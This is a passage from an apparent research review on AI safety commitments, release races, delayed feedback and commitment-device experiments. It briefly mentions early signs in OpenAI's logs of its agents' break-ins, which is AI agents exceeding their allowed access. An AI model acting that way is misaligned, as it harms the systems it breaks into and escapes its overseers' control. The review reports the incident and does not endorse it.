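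In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is the only rule that offers the worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace later. If a rule kept every technology at level 1 for ten years, the regulator would want to drop it after good news in the first year, so the rule would be time-inconsistent. The speed limit avoids this problem because it already includes the response to good and bad news. Other rules can offer the same guarantee, for instance by adding payments that reward the firm for moving up towards the same cap. But once the firm has started moving up, the regulator would do better to cancel those payments, because without them the firm is freer to stop early if it learns something worrying.

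If this result held in practice, a safety regime based on a moving cap would need no commitment device. But the regulator in the model has a constant discount factor, so it has no present bias, and it pursues the same goal throughout. A government under pressure from industry, or one that expects to lose the next election, could still want to raise the cap without any good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that:

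- a single firm controls the technology, so there is no rival to overtake it;
- the technology is either good or bad, and one number describes how far it has progressed;
- the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is never more cautious than society;
- the regulator can see the current level and stop the firm from exceeding the cap.

The last assumption is a strong one for AI because a company can raise a model's capabilities internally long before outsiders see them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a longer lag also makes it harder for rivals to sustain mutual restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

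A regulator also needs a basis for deciding when to move the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A regulator who raised the cap that month for the same reason would have done so when OpenAI's logs already contained the first signs of its agents' break-ins, which were not yet understood.

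### Using the time to reduce the danger

Waiting can reveal a danger and also give researchers time to reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to technologies that may change from bad to good as people develop remedies, and their speed limit keeps both of its properties.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time a developer gains by moving computing power away from capability research. In the main scenario, a developer that spends half of its computing power on capability research reaches a fixed capability goal in 18 months. Halving that share moves the date to month 22.1. The delay is only about four months because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and because the developer's total computing power doubles every six months. Without that growth, the same cut would cause a delay of 7.5 months.

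A slowdown gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing capabilities for longer. Gan separates the risk that accumulates each month at a given capability level from the risk of each step up. Apart from the effect of new safety knowledge, which reduces both risks, a slowdown increases the first and leaves the second unchanged. A company can also fund safety research by serving its customers less, which does not delay new capabilities. Gan finds that this spending should be highest early on, relative to the computing power left for customers, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk.

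In the main scenario, early safety spending funded by customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures depend on one set of risk judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on a fitted rate of progress in safety research, so they are not estimates of the actual danger. The calculation assumes that safety research works on schedule and that everyone can see how a company uses its chips, so it includes neither kind of feedback lag.

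### The release race

A developer with competitors has less freedom to choose a date. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a paper from March 2026 that has not gone through peer review, models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly:

quality at time t = 1 − e^(−t)

The harm to society is the square of the gap between a model's quality and a perfect score of 1. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. If they release together, each gets half. Firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and society gives harm a weight of 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between dates matters.

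A firm without rivals would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in revenue. The socially best time is later, at 2.64, because it accounts for the harm that the firm ignores. With two firms, a plan to release together at 2.40 fails because either firm could release a moment earlier and take 70% of the market instead of 50%. The other would then want to release before it. This undercutting stops at 0.38, where 70% of the market for a crude model is worth as much (0.21) as 30% of the market for a mature one released at 2.40.

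| Release date | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (race) | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2.40 (one firm) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2.64 (best for society) | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Qi measures welfare as the value to customers minus the harm. Welfare is −0.59 when both releases come at 0.38, 0.702 when both come at 2.40, and 0.705 when both come at 2.64. The race therefore causes almost all of the loss, and firms' indifference to harm causes very little.

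Qi has both firms release at 0.38, which doesn't fit the paper's own payoffs. A firm that releases at the same time as its rival gets half the market, worth 0.15, but would get 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. More plausibly, one firm rushes and the other follows with a mature model. Welfare would then be about 0.06, still far below what society could achieve. More rivals make the rush worse. If a third firm joins and the two followers share the remaining 30%, the first release moves forward to about 0.17 under Qi's formula.

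### When a waiting period backfires

A government could respond to such a race by requiring firms to announce a finished model and then wait a fixed time before releasing it. Qi argues that this makes matters worse if firms may not change the model during the wait, as when a drug company can't reformulate a drug under regulatory review. To release at 0.38 after a wait of 0.2, a firm has to finish and announce its model at 0.18. Customers get the model on the same date as before, but its quality is 0.17 instead of 0.32 and its harm rises from 0.46 to 0.69. If the wait is longer than 0.38, firms in Qi's analysis announce immediately, with the crudest model possible.

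This argument assumes that the release date stays at 0.38, but Qi's formula for the firms' profits implies that the wait would move it to 0.58. A wait that applies to both firms postpones their revenue equally, so it doesn't change which of them gains by announcing first. The first firm would still announce at 0.38 and would release the same model after the wait. A freeze would then waste the waiting time without lowering quality. The wait can backfire only if something outside the rule fixes the release date, such as a large customer's deadline or a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait.

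Without a freeze, developers can use the waiting period to improve the model. Qi concludes that this raises quality at release from 0.38 to 0.58. But firms could announce at 0.18, keep working and release at 0.38 as before, so a short wait would change nothing. A waiting period helps only if it is longer than the race would have lasted anyway, or if it starts only once a model has reached a certain standard.

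| Waiting period of 0.2 | First release | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Frozen model, release date fixed from outside | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Frozen model, all firms must wait | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Firms may improve the model and announce early | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Firms may improve the model, clock starts at quality 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The details of a waiting period matter at least as much as its length. A regulator has good reason to freeze the model during the wait, because evaluators can't vouch for a model that has changed since they tested it. But the regulator could instead let the developer make safety improvements during that time and repeat the tests those changes affect.

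Qi prefers a minimum standard because a firm can't meet it by announcing early. In the example, a required quality of 0.93 would lead both firms to release at 2.64. This assumes that regulators can measure the relevant quality. Qi points out that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their deadlines for the technical standards under the EU's AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may amount to a waiting period.

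Firms could also promise each other to wait. Unenforceable promises have no effect in the model, and the first release stays at 0.38. Credible promises, which Qi defines as those whose breach others can observe and punish, can delay it to as late as 2.40. Each firm then earns 0.36, but a firm that breaks its promise by releasing just before the other earns 0.50, so only a penalty of more than 0.14 would deter it. The proof rules out early release by assumption, so it shows what firms gain from promises they are sure to keep but doesn't establish how to ensure that they keep them.

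Qi also assumes that higher quality means less harm, so a perfect AI model is harmless and more development always makes a release safer. This is reasonable for errors and unreliable behaviour, but it limits how well the analysis applies to dangerous capabilities. The if-then commitments described earlier start from the concern that an AI model becomes dangerous because it is good at something, such as breaking into computer networks. For such a model, a later release is safer only if the safeguards improve faster than the dangerous capability.

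In Qi's main model, no one learns about harm, because the harm at each level of quality is known from the start. In an extension, firms can first release to a limited group and observe the results. Limited release is worth more when the possible harm varies more, but a larger first-mover advantage makes firms cut it short. Qi only sketches a proof of this result. If it holds, competition shortens the stage in which developers could learn about harm with the least damage.

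### Learning while decisions are outstanding

Developers release one model after another, often before the results of the previous release are known. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in algorithms that learn from a long series of decisions. They measure an algorithm's performance by its regret, which is how much more it loses in total than it would have lost under the best single policy chosen with hindsight.

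Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how delays affect regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best single choice in hindsight. They found that a delay adds to the regret in a stable environment, where the probabilities of each choice's results stay the same, and multiplies it in an adversarial one, where the results can change from one decision to the next as if an opponent chose them.

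A later result gives an idea of the size. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, developed algorithms for adversarial costs whose regret grows roughly as

√(K + D)

where K is the number of decisions and D is the sum of all the delays, each counted in decisions. With three decisions outstanding at any time, as for the invented company earlier, D is 3K and the limit on regret is twice what it would be without a delay. With six outstanding, the limit is about 2.6 times as high.

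Suppose that regret without a delay would be 10 after 100 decisions and 20 after 400, and that each outstanding decision adds 1 in a stable environment. With three outstanding decisions, regret in the stable environment is 13 after 100 decisions and 23 after 400. In the adversarial environment, it doubles to 20 and 40. The delay therefore adds a fixed amount to a developer's regret in a stable environment, but in an adversarial one the added regret keeps growing as the developer makes more decisions.

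The formula assumes that the learner eventually finds out how every possible choice would have turned out, but a developer usually sees only the results of the choice it made. For that case, Lancewicki and colleagues prove a weaker general limit, (K + D)^(2/3). With three decisions outstanding, this limit is 2.5 times as high as with none, and with six it is 3.7 times as high.

AI developers face both stable and changing environments. A filter that fails on a certain type of file will still fail on it next month, so a late report delays the repair but remains useful. People who try to misuse a model change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, so a late report may describe an attack they have already abandoned. Decisions still awaiting results are therefore a more serious problem for safeguards against misuse than for ordinary faults.

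Making releases smaller and more frequent does little by itself to reduce the total loss. Over 100 months with a six-month lag, the first formula gives a total of about 14 for a release every two months and 26 for a release every month. If each monthly release is only half as big a step, and so puts half as much at stake, its total falls to 13, almost the same as for releases every two months. Shortening the lag to two months would help more, cutting the total for releases every two months from 14 to 10.

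These formulas give upper limits on losses for particular algorithms, so actual losses may be smaller. In Lancewicki and colleagues' model, the opponent sets the delays without reacting to the learner, while a real attacker can watch how a developer responds. Most importantly, the theory adds up losses of limited size over many decisions. An algorithm can have low regret in the long run because it learns from its early mistakes, but that learning doesn't help if one of those mistakes is a release that nobody can undo.

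## Laboratory experiments with delayed feedback and rare accidents

The learning algorithms in the last section record exactly which decisions are still awaiting results. People often don't, and laboratory experiments can measure how much this harms their decisions. The experimenter sets the length of the delay or the chance of an accident, so if two otherwise similar groups behave differently, the delay or the risk is probably the cause. The history of AI companies doesn't allow this comparison, because late results there come together with competition, new staff and new technology. But many participants in the experiments are students playing for a few dollars, and a "late" result may arrive after a few seconds.

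### Forgetting what is already on its way

In the beer distribution game, developed at MIT, four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every simulated week, each player ships beer to the next business down the chain and orders more from the one above. The beer they order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

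In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published in a journal in 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. He had records of 48 games but discarded most because of bookkeeping errors. The only outside change in each game was that customers' purchases rose from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stayed there. Yet the factories' weekly orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases, then collapsed. Backlogs reached 35 cases on average, and a few weeks later unsold stock reached 40. The teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only information available to the players.

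Sterman explains the players' orders with a formula:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − w × beer on order)

Here, a is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and w is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, deliveries take three weeks and a is two-thirds. If w is 1, the player orders 8 extra cases in the first week, 2.7 in the second and 0.9 in the third, or almost 12 in total. If w is 0, the player orders 8 extra cases three weeks in a row, because the shelves look just as empty each time. Twice as much beer arrives as the player needed, and the player then cuts orders too far.

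On average, players took 34% of the beer on order into account (w = 0.34), and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds into account. One factory manager who ignored the beer on order (w = 0) ordered up to 50 cases a week and later had 69 in stock. Another, who counted everything on order, smoothed out the swings that came from further down the chain.

A developer could overlook safety rules that haven't had time to work, just as players in the beer game overlook beer they have already ordered. If new restrictions take three months to reduce incidents and the developer adds one every month until incidents fall, it will end up with three where one might have been enough. It may then repeal too many. Results from the game therefore suggest that a long delay before outcomes appear makes a safety regime swing between too strict and too lax, which differs from a gradual loss of commitment.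 Keeping a list of measures that haven't had time to work might prevent these swings, but penalties for breaking a promise wouldn't.

Uncertainty about demand doesn't fully explain the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how likely each level of demand was, and the swings remained. Time pressure and confusion between players don't fully explain them either. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each participant managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with complete information and no time limit, and still produced booms and busts.

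However, Sterman didn't compare short delays with long ones, so his results show that people handle a delay badly, but not how much worse they would handle a longer one. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied both the length of the delay and the strength of the feedback, which is how much a player's decisions changed the disturbance the player was trying to control. Stronger feedback led to worse control, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay had any effect. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied both factors again. Many experiments of this type have found that delay worsens performance, so Diehl's 1989 result may be an exception. It is still a reason not to assume that every extra month of delay does the same damage.

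When Sterman asked players after the game to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave with a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week. They blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused, and many concluded that they needed better forecasts. But a player who ignores beer already on order would order too much even with a perfect forecast. People who play repeatedly can learn to plan ahead, but often only after a lot of experience. A developer with a six-month outcome lag would need five years to complete ten consecutive rounds.

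A company might do better than an individual because it keeps records. Sterman finds it implausible that a real manager forgets what is on order. He suspects the problem arises between firms, in industries such as construction and machine tools, where each firm knows its own plans but not its competitors'. Similarly, several governments could respond to the same AI incident without knowing what the others were preparing.

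### How quiet periods wear down precautions

Players in the beer game receive plenty of information, but it arrives too late. When accidents are rare, even immediate information can mislead people. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel chose a more expensive radio with a front panel that could be detached to reduce the risk of theft. After only two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching the panel. Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron reported this in a 2006 study of how experience changes the use of a safety device.

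The drivers planned to take a precaution and then found the daily effort too much, which resembles the broken promises in Laibson's model. Present bias could explain this, but so could the way people learn about rare events. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read that its probability is small, but too little when they learn about it from experience. This is partly because they may never have experienced the event and partly because they seem to rely on a small sample of past occasions.

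Suppose the risk of theft is either 1% or 0.1% a night, and a driver initially considers the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, two weeks without a theft should reduce the driver's confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 47%. But if the driver considers only the last five nights, there is a 95% chance that they recall no theft, even at the higher risk. Detaching the panel then seems like wasted effort. Seat belts have the same problem, because almost every trip ends safely and the driver notices only the inconvenience.

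A computer task by Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, has a similar structure. Participants operate a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each and can install an update that prevents a security failure costing 100 points. In one version, the update costs 10 points. If the risk of failure were 2% per trial, skipping the update for a whole period would cost 20 points on average, twice the price of installing it. Yet in 82% of periods nothing would go wrong, and the player who skipped the update would finish 10 points ahead. Someone who judged by three remembered periods would have a 55% chance of recalling no failure at all. (The 2% is only an illustration.)

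People who give rare outcomes too little weight can do too much of an activity as well as too little. *Click or skip*, by Roth, Wänke and Erev, used four laboratory experiments to study why people skip terms and conditions that might save them money but check their phones while driving. Reading the terms usually brings no benefit and a glance at the phone usually does no harm, so people read too little and check too often.

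This suggests that a developer's staff will become less willing to run an evaluation that models almost always pass, even if one failure in fifty would justify the whole effort. An evaluation that regularly finds small faults would be easier to sustain, although those faults may matter less.

It is unclear how strongly this applies to a company's leadership, because a board can read a written estimate of a risk and also look back on a dozen releases without a disaster. Research on such choices has mostly given people either a description of the risk or experience of it, so it provides little evidence about which would influence a board more when it has both. A long delay between decisions and outcomes would probably make recent experience more misleading, because it would include even fewer of the accidents that recent decisions cause.

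### Small penalties that almost always follow

If people base their choices on what usually happens, the chance of a penalty matters more than its size. Suppose a worker saves 0.5 by skipping a safety check. A fine of 100 with a 1% chance of being caught and a fine of 2 with a 50% chance both cost the worker 1 on average, so either should deter someone who calculates the average cost. But a worker who relies on memories of the last five skipped checks has a 95% chance of recalling no fine under the first system and a 3% chance under the second, so the large, rare fine will often fail to deter them.

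Erev and his colleagues have argued for small penalties that are very likely to follow a violation, so that breaking a safety rule usually leads to regret. An intervention in 11 Israeli factories used this approach. Most workers were happy to take part, and the use of protective equipment improved. A factory is a more realistic setting than a computer game, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself rule out other causes of the improvement.

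Increasing a penalty can also backfire, even when it is applied reliably. *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants chose repeatedly between a safe option and two risky ones. In the first, the safe option had the best average return, and the experimenters taxed the more attractive risk. A modest tax improved safety, but too high a tax made it worse. If participants had used all their past experience, a high tax should have led to the fewest accidents. One likely reason it didn't is that a heavy tax can push people towards the untaxed risk instead of the safe option.

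AI companies face a similar choice. If a rule makes public release expensive but leaves internal use free, a company may use a risky model internally for longer, so small penalties would have to cover both. A charge for every late evaluation report would work well because missed deadlines are common enough to notice and easy to prove. Small penalties would be less useful for the most serious breaches, which may happen only once. A company with lawyers may also calculate its expected fines from the written rules instead of relying on memory, which would reduce the advantage of small fines over large ones.

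### How quickly rivals can react

The theory of delayed monitoring predicts that rivals find restraint harder to sustain when they discover cheating late. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested a closely related question with undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and fewer than 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned more than 10 and the other player earned nothing.

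Each round lasted 60 seconds. Some students could switch at any moment and saw the other player's choice immediately. Others played the minute in eight steps and saw the other player's choice only at the end of each step. A third group learned the other player's choice only when the minute ended. Everyone played against a new opponent each round. The table gives the share of time a typical pair spent cooperating after the first 12 rounds.

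| Points for a lone defector | Points each if both defect | Switch at any time | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea then split the minute into 2 to 60 steps, using the payoffs in the second row. Cooperation never became established with two or four steps. It rose steadily as the number of steps increased and, with 60 steps, came close to the level among players who could switch at any time.

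Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games. Nobody can punish a defection at the end, so both players should defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate just before the end, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea attribute the students' behaviour to how little they risk by being patient. With the payoffs in the second row, a player who keeps cooperating until the other defects misses up to 8 points of extra profit and 4 points of protection, but only for the fraction of the minute it takes to react. At the students' typical reaction time of about 0.6 seconds, the loss is at most 0.12 points out of 10. If the minute is divided into eight steps, the maximum loss is 1.5 points, and with two steps it is 6.

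The loss from defecting too early follows the opposite pattern. A player who defects half a minute before their opponent would have loses about 2.9 points if reactions are almost immediate, 2.3 with eight steps and nothing with two. Players who are unsure when their opponent will defect should therefore lean towards waiting when reactions are fast, but not when they are slow.

The repeated-game models described earlier have a threshold at which restraint becomes possible. In the experiment, average behaviour changed more gradually, so a modest reduction in reaction time could help even if it didn't bring a pair to full cooperation. But a reduction from 30 seconds to 15 had no effect, because both were too slow. The effect depends on reaction time as a share of the whole game. If two AI companies expected their race to last two years and needed three months to discover a breach and respond,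 their position would resemble the eight-step game, in which cooperation ranged from none to 75% depending on the payoffs.

The students were also more forgiving than the companies in those models, which abandon their promise for good after a breach. When players could switch at any time, pairs returned to cooperation after 85% of the defections that came before the last ten seconds. An accidental or brief breach of a safety agreement might therefore be repairable, as long as the other side sees it quickly and can tell when it ends.

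With fewer steps, players learned of a defection later and also had fewer chances to respond, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. An AI company can act at any time but may not learn what a rival has done until months later. The students' information was also always correct, so the experiment can't test whether delay helps when information is noisy.

Some evidence suggests that fast reactions also matter to organisations. Friedman and Oprea cite a computer system that, from the early 1990s, let airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. Rivals that can monitor one another closely may use that ability to sustain a safety promise, but also to overcharge customers.

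### Delays between AI agents

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (February 2026) used AI agents instead of students. Pairs of agents played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma, with both agents in a pair running on the same language model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent chose once a second, and its choice took effect and became visible to the other after a fixed delay of between 0 and 20 seconds. The researchers told the agents about the delay and instructed them to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

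For both models, mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds of the game was highest with no delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection barely changed, so the lost cooperation was mainly replaced by periods in which one agent cooperated while the other defected. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote in its reasoning that the lack of retaliation was a sign that its opponent was patient, and it defected.

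Nishimoto and colleagues argue that a moderate delay makes defection tempting and starts a chain of retaliation. They suggest that with a longer delay, retaliation comes so late that fewer chains develop. In their simple simulation, each agent usually copied the other's last visible move but sometimes defected, more often when the delay was longer. The simulation produced a similar dip and recovery.

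The dip fits the results with students, but the recovery may come from the experiment's design. With a 20-second delay, an agent that defects at the start sees the first response at second 40, just as the measurement begins. The agents' record of past moves also covers only 15 seconds, so by the time an agent sees the retaliation, its own defection is no longer in the record. A longer game and a longer memory might remove the recovery.

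The evidence is also narrow. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten games for each delay and gave every agent the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. Their results concern how such agents might behave when they negotiate or share resources over a slow connection. Cooperation between two agents recovered at a 20-second delay, but companies have contracts, reputations and months to think, so this is no reason to expect that AI developers would keep their promises better if they learned of each other's breaches later.

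## Field experiments on commitment devices

Economists have tested commitment devices on savers, smokers, students and patients. They usually offer the device to a random part of a sample, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. These trials last weeks or months and put people's own money or health at stake, so they resemble a safety commitment more closely than a 60-second laboratory game does. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies of how many people accept such offers. Many people accept, but far fewer do what they planned.

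### Locked accounts, deposits, deadlines and pledges

A locked savings account prevents withdrawals until a set date or until the saver reaches a target amount. In a trial published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered one to 710 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. About 28% opened an account, and after a year the offer had raised savings by 81% on average. But *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), a review of such trials, reports that half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the first. Only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year.

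With a forfeited deposit, people hand over money and lose it if they fail to meet their goal. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested this with smokers in the Philippines. The smokers paid into an account for six months, then took a nicotine test and lost their savings if they failed. Only 11% accepted the offer, and 66% of those failed. But the offer raised the share of smokers who passed by three percentage points. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it caused about a quarter of them to quit. The effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, six months after the deposits ended.

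Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor (2015) paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks. They then invited some of these employees to stake their own money on a promise not to go 14 days without a visit. Only 12% did so, and 63% of those kept the promise. The payments alone had little lasting effect, but the group that could also stake money was still using the gym more often several years later.

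A self-set deadline can also serve as a commitment device. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let executives on a university course choose their own deadlines for three essays, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. The executives could have chosen the last day of term for all three, but by John's count, 68% set earlier deadlines, and everyone met them. In a second study, proofreaders who set their own deadlines did better than those with a single final deadline, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers.

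A laboratory study by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman had mixed results. When participants had one task, 57% of those who could set a deadline finished on time, compared with 46% of those who couldn't. With three tasks, the figures were 37% and 47%. The researchers didn't accept late work, so a participant who chose an unrealistic deadline lost the whole payment for that task.

A public pledge puts the pledger's reputation at stake. Most AI safety commitments take this form, but none of these trials measures the effect of a pledge on its own. John gives the example of someone who plans to run a marathon and tells friends about it. If the fear of embarrassment is weaker than laziness, that person misses the health benefits and is also embarrassed.

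### Paying in advance for a benefit nobody can feel

High blood pressure is a closer parallel to AI safety than an unwritten essay. Patients usually have no symptoms, treatment takes time and money now, and nobody can point to the stroke it prevented years later. In *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied 1,725 adults in four villages in Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. Most knew they had the condition, but only half of those who knew took medication for it.

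A doctor held a clinic in each village every week, and patients were supposed to go three times in six months. A visit cost 30 rupees, about an hour's pay at the minimum wage for farm work. One third of the patients paid at each visit. Another third could sign a fixed contract and pay 135 rupees in advance. This covered three visits plus a deposit of 45 rupees, of which they would get back 15 at each visit. The remaining third could pay for three visits in advance and choose their own deposit, which could be zero. Half of each group also got a 50% discount on the fee.

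| Offer | Accepted the contract | Saw the doctor at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at each visit | – | 8.9% |
| Fixed contract | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Contract with self-chosen deposit | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | – | 14.5% |
| Half price, fixed contract | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Half price, self-chosen deposit | 38.7% | 13.7% |

The contracts had no detectable effect on attendance. The discount increased attendance, and adding a contract to it brought no further improvement. Depending on the contract, between 62% and 77% of the people who had paid for one never saw the doctor. Blood pressure and weight didn't improve either, but with so few extra visits the trial could hardly show whether the treatment works.

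Patients with the full-price fixed contract paid for 136 visits and made 47. They spent 5,415 rupees on fees and deposits lost for missed visits, or 115 rupees per visit made. A visit would have to be worth almost four times its normal price for these patients to break even as a group.

Bai and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. About two thirds of the patients lived within a kilometre of the clinic, and they could go every week for six months, so one busy week can't explain the result. Two weeks before the contracts expired, staff visited a random half of the patients at home to remind them about the clinic, but the reminders had no effect.

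Doubts about the treatment explain part of the low attendance. In a comparison they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers looked at 439 patients who trusted the clinic and believed that regular monitoring could keep them healthy. In this group, 6.5% of those offered nothing saw the doctor at least once, compared with 19.5% of those offered a half-price contract with a self-chosen deposit. But the discount alone raised the figure to about 17%, so the contract itself added little even for these patients.

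It is harder to tell how much the delay in the benefit contributed, because the trial had no comparison group with an illness that treatment relieves quickly. One clue is that these patients typically paid 150 rupees per visit when they needed treatment, five times the price of the preventive visit, so they were evidently willing to pay doctors when they felt ill. Bai and colleagues also recorded attendance for a month after the contracts expired, but they don't report the result. The contracts had so little effect while they were in force that hardly any could have lasted.

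### Contracts too weak to work

Bai and colleagues argue that patients would pay for a contract and then ignore it because they knew they had a present bias but underestimated it. The researchers estimate that β, the weight patients gave to later benefits when the time came to act, averaged about 0.37. The patients expected it to be about 0.80.

Suppose a patient values the future benefits of a visit at 85 rupees, the effort of going is equivalent to losing 50, and the fee is 30. Ahead of time, the patient wants to go, because 85 is more than the combined 80. The patient expects the benefit to feel like only 68 on the day (0.80 × 85), which is less than 80 but more than the 50 that would remain if the fee were already paid. The patient therefore pays in advance and sees no need for an extra deposit. On the day, the benefit feels like 31 (0.37 × 85), and the patient stays at home. A refund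 of 15 rupees would raise this to 46, which is still less than 50, but a refund of 19 or more would have been enough.

Most patients who were offered a contract with a self-chosen deposit turned it down, and over 80% of those who signed one set the deposit at zero. In Bai and colleagues' simulations of contracts without a discount, offering a contract with no deposit costs patients an average of 4 rupees each. A deposit of 15 rupees per visit raises the average loss to 5 rupees, because most buyers still stay at home and lose more money. A deposit of 30 rupees produces an average gain of 7 rupees, because most buyers attend their visits. Nobody has tested the larger deposit in these villages. The simulations also leave out tight budgets and uncertainty about the future, either of which could deter people from signing a stronger contract.

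John found the same pattern among 913 people, mostly women, in the southern Philippines. Half could open an account that required regular deposits, usually weekly, for three to six months. Anyone who fell three deposits behind paid a fee to charity, in an amount they had chosen at the start. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10), nearly three times as much as an offer of a locked account with no required deposits. Yet 55% of those who opened the account with regular deposits defaulted. The smallest permitted fee was roughly a day's wage, and 80% had chosen it.

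Emergencies such as illness or job loss can't easily explain these defaults. Such emergencies struck about 3% of people a week, but 31% of the savers stopped right after the first deposit. If emergencies had been the main cause, the defaults would have been spread more evenly over the term. Overconfidence fits the timing better, and John's surveys offer some support for it. Savers with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often, so trouble at home may have contributed.

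When the term ended, about two thirds of the successful savers signed up for a second round, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. Some people evidently learned that the contract didn't suit them, but only after losing money.

### Signing up for the wrong reasons

Accepting a commitment device may not be a sign of self-knowledge. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so it should appeal only to people who want extra pressure to exercise, yet 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the condition was eight visits and 32% when it was 16.

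The researchers then offered members $80 if they came fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, although few people need help to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Many probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and some may have felt they ought to say yes. In Punjab, 12% of the patients who bought a contract later mentioned persuasion or social pressure as a reason.

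Some gym members received a record of their past visits and a warning that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will come. This made them less likely to accept a contract to exercise more. The contracts did increase visits, by an average of about 3.5 per member over the four weeks among those randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition. But the researchers estimate that people who chose the contracts ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80 that depended on it.

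The number of companies that sign a safety pledge is therefore weak evidence of how many will keep it. The sixteen companies at the Seoul summit made their promises in front of governments and rivals, so they were probably under more pressure than a gym member answering a survey.

### What makes a device hold

The trials in the table measure success in different ways, so only large differences between their results mean much. In the second row's trial, by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015), data-entry workers could choose a daily target and lost half of that day's pay if they missed it. The weight-loss figures come from commercial bets people made on their own dieting.

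| Device | Cost of failing | Accepted | Succeeded, of those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay deadlines | 1% of the grade per day | 68% | 100% |
| Data-entry targets | Half the day's pay | 36% | 97% |
| Gym promise | Own stake, $58 on average | 12% | 63% |
| Regular savings deposits | Usually 150 to 300 pesos | 27% | 45% |
| Smoking deposit | The savings in the account | 11% | 34% |
| Doctor's visits (at least one) | Prepaid fees and any deposit | 14–39% | 23–38% |
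| Weight-loss bets | Own stake, $143 on average | – | 20% |

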